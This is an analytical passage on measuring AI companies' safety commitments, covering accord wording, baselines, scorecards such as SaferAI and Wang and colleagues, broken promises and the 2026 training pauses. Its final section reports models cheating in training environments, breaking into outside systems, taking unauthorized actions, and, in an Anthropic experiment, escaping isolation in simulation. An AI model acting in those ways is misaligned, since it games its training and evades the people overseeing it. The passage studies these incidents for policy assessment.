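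The average is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for METR's arrangement at Anthropic. National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications, independence standards or methods for auditors, so a company could arrange a much better audit than this score suggests, or one that barely counts as an audit.

### Two invented signatories

Suppose companies A and B sign the accord. Company A has firmly promised internal controls, a checking team and a board committee, but only aims to use an external auditor. Company B has firmly promised internal controls and aims to set up a checking team, but has never mentioned auditors or a board committee. The baseline is each company's earlier undertakings. Each of the four layers has a weight of 1/4.

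| Layer | A's baseline | A's gain, literal reading | A's gain, firm reading | B's baseline | B's gain, literal reading | B's gain, firm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking team | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| External auditor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Board committee | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Excess (average gain) | | 0 | 1/12 | | 1/6 | 5/12 |

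The two companies signed the same 308 words, yet the four results range from 0 to 5/12. Switching from the literal to the firm reading multiplies B's excess by 2.5. Under the firm reading, the difference in baselines makes B's excess five times A's.

B earns more credit because it had promised less, so the result can't be used to rank the companies' overall commitments. Before they signed, A's promises had an average depth of 7/12 and B's had an average depth of 1/4. Under the firm reading, both rise to 2/3. Under the literal reading, A stays at 7/12 and B rises to 5/12, so A still has the stronger commitments even though its excess is zero. Publishing the starting level next to the excess would make this clear.

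Under the literal reading, the accord is weaker than several of the companies' earlier promises, but it does not cancel any earlier undertaking, so both companies' withdrawals are zero. If it replaced those promises, A's withdrawals would be 1/4, because three of A's layers would each fall by 1/3, and B's would be 1/12.

### Baselines for the real signatories

AI Central's newsletter essay *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every signatory already operates all four layers. If so, the accord adds nothing to existing practice. The essay mentions that the leading developers have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, but these don't quite match what the accord describes. An outside evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability without checking whether the company's monitoring works. The claim is more plausible for OpenAI than for all six companies, because in October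 METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents.

Even if AI Central is right about existing practice, the accord could exceed the companies' earlier commitments. Five of the six signatories had joined the 2023 White House commitments, and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) finds that the accord closely echoes the 2023 agreement but goes further in one respect by committing companies to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle.

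The published wording does not support that claim. It calls for an independent external "auditor or evaluator" but does not require companies to embed evaluators or give them a right to speak out. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to embed evaluators, so this promise belongs in their baselines. The auditor layer may add nothing for those two companies, because the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor. Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right" in response to Amodei's proposal, but an endorsement is not a pledge, so xAI's baseline stays the same.

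The auditor layer exceeds Californian law under either reading, but the legal baseline will rise in 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement begins for the companies it covers. If companies A and B were both subject to the Illinois law and signed the same accord in 2028, the baseline for the external auditor would be 1. Under the firm reading, A's excess would fall from 1/12 to zero and B's from 5/12 to 1/4.

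### The December deadlines

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to consider how the government should handle AI, so it should finish around mid-February 2027. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

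On 3 December, task force members met the signatories and set deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The wording of the White House statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes, differs between layers:

| Layer | December wording | Depth |
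|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027 | 2/3 |
| Checking team | Form a team by 31 December | 1 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor by 31 December | 1 |
| Board committee | "Will aim to" have a committee meet by 31 January to review compliance | 1/3 |

The promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is testable because an outsider who knows the facts can tell whether a company has done so. The minimum standards get only 2/3 because nobody has said what they must contain. The aim for the board committee concerns when it meets and does not cancel the September text, under which the committee still scores 1/3 or 2/3.

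With these scores, A's excess for the accord and the deadlines together is 1/4 under either reading. B's is 1/2 under the literal reading and 7/12 under the firm one. With the deadlines included, the dispute over "should" no longer affects A's result and changes B's by only 1/12, compared with 1/4 in September.

The higher scores reflect more precise wording, not tougher requirements. A company could satisfy the December wording with a two-person team and an auditor who sees very little. Because the statement came from the White House, an assessor should also check it against any terms the companies publish themselves.

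### Choosing items and weights

One could argue for unequal weights. An assessor who considers outside scrutiny the most valuable part of the accord might give the external auditor half the total weight and each of the other layers a sixth. Under the firm reading of the September text, A's excess would double to 1/6 and B's would rise from 5/12 to 1/2. If the internal controls had half the weight instead, A's excess would be 1/18 and B's 5/18.

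B gains at least as much as A on every layer, so no choice of weights can put A ahead, although the weights can change the size of the difference. Assessors should make this comparison before they argue about weights, because weights can reverse the order of two commitments only if each gains more than the other on some items.

How the assessor divides the text into items can matter just as much. The accord's internal controls include monitoring for dangerous abilities and preventing models from accessing outside systems. Suppose company A had already made a firm promise on monitoring but none on preventing such access. Scoring the layer as a whole would hide this gap. If the assessor split the layer into two items with weights of 1/8 each, the second would rise from 0 to 2/3 under the firm reading and add 1/12 to the total. A's excess would double, from 1/12 to 1/6, with no change in the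 accord or in A's earlier promises.

The assessor should therefore fix the items in advance, as with coverage weights. If new wording requires splitting an item, as the wording on hacking does here, the assessor can publish the result with and without the split.

### Averages and the weakest item

A weighted average lets a strong item compensate for a weak one, which is questionable for the accord because its layers depend on each other. An excellent auditor achieves little if no one on the board has to act on the report, and a diligent board committee can't correct problems that neither the internal team nor the auditor finds. An assessor might therefore judge a set of commitments by its weakest item.

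The rule has to apply to the depth of the promises before and after signature, not to the gains. Neither A nor B gains anything on internal controls, so the smallest gain is zero for both, whatever happens elsewhere. The depth of the weakest item is more informative:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Before signature | 1/3 | 0 |
| After, literal reading | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, firm reading | 2/3 | 2/3 |

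By this measure, the accord brings B level with A under either reading, whereas the average does so only under the firm reading. The rule has serious drawbacks. It ignores every improvement except those to the weakest item, so a company with one gap that is hard to close gets no credit for closing three others. A single doubtful score can also determine the result. The rule makes sense where one missing step would defeat the others. It is less suitable for a list of separate undertakings, such as the eight White House commitments of 2023, where a company that neglects research on climate change can still protect its model weights.

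Choosing between an average and a weakest-item rule changes how real safety frameworks rank on SaferAI's scores. Anthropic averages 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, but on risk analysis, the weakest dimension for both, Anthropic scores 21 per cent and OpenAI 28. OpenAI would therefore come first under a weakest-item rule. xAI would fall from joint eighth to joint last because it scores 5 per cent for risk treatment.

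### Why rankings disagree

SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21 and 20 per cent. Two other scorecards put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. One is AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scores developers on what they do to avert extreme risks. The other is the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks.

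This is partly because the scorecards measure different things. SaferAI graded only the text of the companies' frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch and the Index also cover conduct. Safety frameworks are one of the Index's six domains, which also include risk assessment and information sharing. If all six counted equally, a one-point lead on frameworks would add only a sixth of a point to the total, and a small advantage in any other domain could outweigh it.

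SaferAI's own scores could also produce the opposite order, with no new evidence:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| Treatment | 20% | 27% | −7 |
| Identification | 23% | 22% | +1 |
| Analysis | 27% | 21% | +6 |

With equal weights, Meta's lead is (3 − 7 + 1 + 6) / 4, or 0.75 points. If treatment has weight w and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, the lead is 10(1 − w)/3 − 7w, which reaches zero when w is 10/31, or about 32 per cent. Someone who gives treatment a third of the weight instead of a quarter would therefore rank Google DeepMind first. That weighting is also reasonable, so the two frameworks are better described as tied.

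Such disagreements don't mean that one of the scorecards is wrong. A ranking by excess would need the same test, in which the assessor varies the weights within a range that critics would accept and reports only the differences in rank that hold throughout that range.

### One number or a profile

A single number is easy to compare and remember. A legislator comparing a dozen developers may not read a table for each, and a company may find a low ranking harder to ignore than a table of fractions. Assessors who give a total also have to state their weights. Readers who see only a table will apply their own weights, often without noticing.

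But companies with very different problems can have the same total. Company B's excess of 5/12 under the firm reading comes from its checking team, external auditor and board committee. Suppose company C already had a firm promise of a board committee and an aim to use an auditor, but had promised neither internal controls nor a checking team. Its gains would be 2/3 for controls, 2/3 for the team, 1/3 for the auditor and 0 for the board, so its excess would also be 5/12. C's excess would include a new promise of controls, while B's comes only from adding people to oversee controls it had already promised.

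A legislator could draw the wrong conclusion from the total. If the proposed law required external audits, the relevant figure would be the gain on the auditor layer, which is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. If the law concerned the monitoring of models during training, B's promise would add nothing and C's would add 2/3. A profile of the separate scores answers both questions. For A and B in September, it could look like this:

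| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth before signature | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| Excess over earlier undertakings | 0 to 1/12 | 1/6 to 5/12 |
| Withdrawals | 0 | 0 |
| Layers that gain under the firm reading | External auditor | Checking team, external auditor, board committee |
| Verification of the accord | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The profile can still include the total, given as a range with its baseline named. Averaging the rows into one grade would mix old promises with new ones and hide the low verification score. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom. A reader who shares that concern would look first at the verification row, which is the same for both companies however much each has promised.

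## Where scores overstate improvement and where they miss it

A company can raise its score on most of these measures by rewriting a document, but the public is safer only if the new text changes what the company does in a way that reduces risk. Suppose a developer promises ten new tests and runs six, four of which it would have run anyway. The promise has added two tests. If one of those two finds a dangerous ability and the developer removes it, the ten promised tests have led to one reduction in risk.

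Scores can also miss improvements. A developer that improved its security without announcing it would gain nothing on an index of policy documents, and one that withdrew a promise but continued the practice would lose points.

### The White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of promises with conduct, scoring the 16 White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator comes from a passage in the commitments, and a company earns the point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, support it. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses do not count.

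Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 per cent. If each awarded points to about 53 per cent of the pairs, as in the final scores, they would agree on about half the pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, would then be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

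OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent. The mean was 53 per cent. The top four are each one point apart, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so small scoring changes could reorder them. Weighting commitments equally, rather than indicators, puts Microsoft ahead of Google.

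| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of weaknesses by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% or 17% |

The study's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for the security of model weights, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Palantir's score accounts for the difference. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points, for a total of 11 out of 48, or 22.9 per cent. Without those points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7 per cent.

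The text of the study supports the lower figure. It lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero and names Anthropic as the only company to disclose a programme against insider threats. It also gives Palantir an overall score of 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the table, a difference of exactly three scoring points. Removing those points would lower the mean for all companies from 53.3 to 52.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues' conference abstract gives 52 per cent.

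### Credit without a change in conduct

The high average score for watermarking, 92.2 per cent, is partly an artefact of the scoring. The commitment concerns AI-generated sound and images, and Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of signatories that made no models producing either. The eight companies to which the commitment applied averaged 83.9 per cent.

Excluding the inapplicable items would remove 32 points that companies received for doing nothing. The overall share of points awarded would fall from 53 to 50 per cent. Anthropic would score 20 out of 26, or 76.9 per cent, which would almost eliminate its lead over Google. The score of a company with 11 points out of 30, four of them by default, would fall from 37 to 27 per cent.

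This correction makes scores harder to compare, because companies are no longer scored on the same items. It also requires assessors to judge which items apply to which companies. Wang and colleagues point out that securing model weights makes little sense for companies that largely do not develop models, yet such companies scored zero for it. Scoring companies on items that did not fit them therefore raised scores on watermarking and may have lowered them on security. An assessor who excluded only the items on which a company did badly would introduce a new bias.

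All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. For six of them, including Nvidia and Apple, this was the only point for information sharing. It was one of Apple's four points in the study. The commitment was to "establish or join" a forum, so membership does count as keeping it. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used the consortium to share non-public information with the government, and only seven companies earned a point for a forum that shares information about risks.

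An assessor could measure improvement by awarding the point only when a company contributes something, such as a warning about a new way around safeguards. But a useful forum restricts who can see such warnings, so an outsider might have to rely on the forum to confirm that a company had contributed.

Yes-or-no indicators also give the same credit to strong and weak versions of a practice. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said that a bug bounty could arguably comply with the commitments while excluding many problems with models. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, but Wang and colleagues later gave all three a point for including AI systems in their bounties. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for positive steps that other conduct undermined. Meta earned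 the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse material.

The early signatories' higher scores may be the most misleading result for anyone trying to measure improvement. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6. The two-month difference in signing can hardly explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the study's cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

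The scores of individual companies support this explanation. The six early signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent, which was below the later group's average. One company is weak evidence for the explanation, but its score shows that signing early did not guarantee a high score.

Fixing the baseline at a past date would separate old practices from new ones. Suppose that scoring documents from June 2023 on the same 30 indicators had given the early group 62 per cent and the later group 35 per cent. The early group would have gained 7 points and the later group almost 10, so the later group would have improved more despite its lower final score.

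Such a baseline is hard to reconstruct because companies often take old documents down and may never have disclosed some practices. Anyone using one also has to specify which version of a document it is based on. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from February to May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. "Compared with Anthropic's policy in early 2026" could therefore refer to any of several versions.

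### Promises that companies did not keep

When the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, each company that had no framework and no duty to write one would have immediately earned full credit for exceeding its prior obligations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, by December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a framework.

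*Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, while Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The list's March 2025 version still did not include NVIDIA among the published frameworks, so NVIDIA had missed the deadline, though it later kept its promise.

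At least one of the six still had no framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June, found none for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It also urged Mistral to publish a "full" framework and gave the company an F for frameworks.

Z.ai nevertheless received a D− on frameworks, because the Institute's grade largely reflects regulation in China. Unless a reader removes the effect of that regulation, the grade overstates what Z.ai has undertaken voluntarily.

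xAI kept its Seoul promise late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on behalf of the watchdog the Midas Project, describes xAI's draft of February 2025 as largely made up of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August. By early December 2026, xAI had therefore had a full framework for about 16 of the 22 months since the deadline. This is much better than Z.ai's record but worse than that of a company that published on time. A yes-or-no score at either end of the period would have hidden the delay.

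In July 2025, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on tests and risks that developers usually publish with a major model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that xAI had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI may therefore have kept a promise to test its models but broken a promise to report on them.

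xAI published its first model card in August 2025, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It has since published others, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. xAI's *Trust & Safety* web page states that the company publishes a detailed card for each frontier model. But Forkast, a news site, reported that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 without one. If that single report is accurate and no card followed, xAI has broken the newer promise as well.

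xAI's August 2025 framework also shows how a precise promise can fail at both steps between a higher score and lower risk. It set a limit for deployment: a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The promise is firm and testable, so it earns the highest depth score. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. The text had not changed what the company did.

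A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent and so met the limit. But AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. If that is right, even perfect compliance would have done little to reduce that risk, and a developer could focus on improving a MASK score that hardly matters.

In other cases, companies and critics disagree about whether a promise applied. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Critics argued that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Also in February 2026, it relied on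 an older model's evaluations for an updated Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for the older model. After further questions, Google told Gallagher's group that it had run additional safety evaluations.

Separate scores for text and conduct would show these gaps. The text score could stay the same while the conduct score reflected what the company did for each release. Scoring conduct takes much more work than grading a framework once, because someone has to check every release. Disputed cases also need a range of scores, with OpenAI getting credit for keeping the promise under its own reading and none under the critics' reading.

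### Practices kept private

A low score for conduct may mean only that a company has published little. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House commitments did not ask companies to show the public what they had done. The problem is clearest for security, where a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

Public documents supported eight of the 48 possible points for the security of model weights, excluding Palantir's disputed three. The other 40 are unknown, so companies could actually have satisfied anywhere from 17 to 100 per cent of the points. Reporting this range avoids counting a lack of disclosure as failure, but a range this wide is of little use to a legislator.

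Companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had publicly satisfied each of the three security indicators. A company could also confirm that it limits access to model weights without saying where it stores them or who can reach them.

Scores based on public documents can also miss improvements that a company discloses late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes security work that began in early April. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria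 for returning to their normal work. Someone who scored Anthropic from public documents in July could have missed much of this effort.

Auditors could examine confidential evidence and publish only whether a company satisfied each indicator. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so checking all 16 White House signatories at that level would cost about $5 million to $10 million. Readers would have to trust the auditors, and the auditors' files would become a target for thieves. If only some companies agreed to an audit, an index would have to publish audited and public scores separately because they would not be comparable.

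An audit also cannot improve a weak standard. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Asking auditors to apply the same published indicators to every company would reduce this problem.

### Vague wording and legal risk

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Lawyers have reason to advise vaguer wording, because precise promises in a compliance framework are easier to break, and California can fine large developers that break them.

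Suppose a developer promises that outside experts "will" test every major release, and they do. After the law takes effect, the developer's lawyers change "will" to "may", but the tests continue. The depth score falls from 1 to 0, although the change doesn't immediately make the public less safe.

Gallagher sees something similar at Anthropic, whose compliance framework, unlike its voluntary policy, attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher regards this as an attempt to commit to as little as possible. But a company that intended to maintain all of its safeguards would write the same two documents if it were concerned about liability.

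The fine alone is a poor explanation for vague wording. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion at the time, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.005 per cent of that. But an official finding that a company broke its safety rules could also damage its reputation or help someone suing it, so lawyers might still prefer vague words such as "may".

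A precise promise can also make a company's own assessments less reliable. Holden Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a policy that requires an expensive response at a fixed threshold gives staff a reason to decide that a model is just below it. Such a policy would score higher than a vague one even if it made the company's risk assessments less candid.

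Scoring text and conduct separately would show that the developer in the example had weakened its promise but kept its tests. But a good conduct score could make the weaker text seem harmless, even though new managers could stop the tests without breaking any promise. Vague text also makes conduct harder to score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that nobody can determine whether a company has kept a commitment that is too vague. The assessor would have to choose a standard, such as outside tests for every major release, and apply it regardless of what the company had promised.

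### Promises that become law

A successful voluntary commitment can lose its measured value when legislators adopt it. For example, xAI signed the Seoul commitments before SB 53 existed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) states that it complies with SB 53, and the company issued a new version in June 2026. xAI still publishes a framework, but doing so no longer exceeds the law.

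The measures give different results for a hypothetical developer that promises in May 2024 to publish a framework, include risk thresholds in it, review it every year, and withhold any model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds. SB 53 later requires the first three.

| | May 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts promised | 4 | 4 |
| Parts that the law requires | 0 | 3 |
| Excess over the law on that date | 4 | 1 |
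| Excess over the law of May 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| Parts carried out | 2 | 4 |

The excess over current law falls by three-quarters even though the developer's conduct improves. The public is also better protected against a reversal, because California can now enforce most of the developer's promises with fines.

A baseline fixed at the date of the promise removes the apparent decline. But it still shows four parts of excess after three have become compulsory, so it would mislead a legislator who wanted to know what remained voluntary. It also gives early signatories higher scores. A developer that made the same promise in December 2026 would have an excess of only one part, even if the two companies then behaved identically. Reporting both baselines solves this but adds another number to explain.

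### The training pauses of 2026

A score based on promises also misses precautions that nobody promised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing after their models broke into outside systems. Whether these pauses went beyond their commitments depends on what each company's framework required at the time.

OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards during development only for Critical models. In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. In August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

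| Action | What the framework required | Beyond the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Appropriate security controls for High models | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment | No explicit pause below the Critical level | Probably, at least for other models than Astra |
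| OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements | Sufficient safeguards during development if the model is Critical | Little or nothing |
| OpenAI delays its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August | Sufficient safeguards during development, without a fixed standard | Uncertain |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments in April | No commitment to pause | Yes |
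| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments after the July disclosures | No commitment to pause | Yes |

The restrictions on Astra are the best example of a framework affecting a company's conduct. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), so pausing work in August may have gone slightly beyond what the framework's text required.

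The framework may not have been the only cause. OpenAI cited both Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face breach a month earlier as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. The framework's promise also required some restriction but left OpenAI to decide in August how strict it would be. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical models.

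The two-week pause is harder to classify. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face breach and included some of Astra's training, but does not give exact dates. The rule for Critical models did not apply to any part of the pause before 7 August, when OpenAI first thought Astra might be Critical. One could still argue that the breach showed existing security controls were inadequate, and that continuing would have violated the rule for High models. OpenAI said its new approach "extends beyond" the framework. In November, OpenAI said it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards, which is closer to the framework's existing rule on deployment.

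Anthropic's actions went further beyond its promises. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments, the tasks on which it trains models by trial and reward, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of these environments, including tasks that models could complete by cheating. After disclosing three incidents in July, it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the decision.

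Anthropic's score for promising to pause fell from 2/3 to zero in February, if one ignores the old policy's exception for competitors. By August the company had paused parts of its work several times, so an index of promises would show a decline just as its conduct became more cautious. But those pauses affected only particular environments and evaluations. They are weak evidence that Anthropic would make the much larger sacrifice of halting a whole model's training, as it had once promised.

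Some evidence suggests that this work on training environments reduces risk. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked outside systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports removing faulty environments, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and the attacks were only simulated.

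The real incidents show the limits of such precautions. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Its reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company would still have earned credit on a conduct score for carrying out those audits.

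Giving credit for conduct that no promise required would correct the omission, but it could reward the wrong company. OpenAI and Anthropic paused partly because their models had already caused harm. A developer that had isolated its models properly from the start might have had no reason to pause, and would get no credit if the score counted only weeks without training. The score should record what prompted each pause and compare the response with the danger.

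Pauses are also temporary, and most of the training the two companies stopped had resumed by September. Lasting changes may be better evidence of improvement. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Committing that much computing power suggests a real change in conduct, though the company could still reduce the monitoring later.
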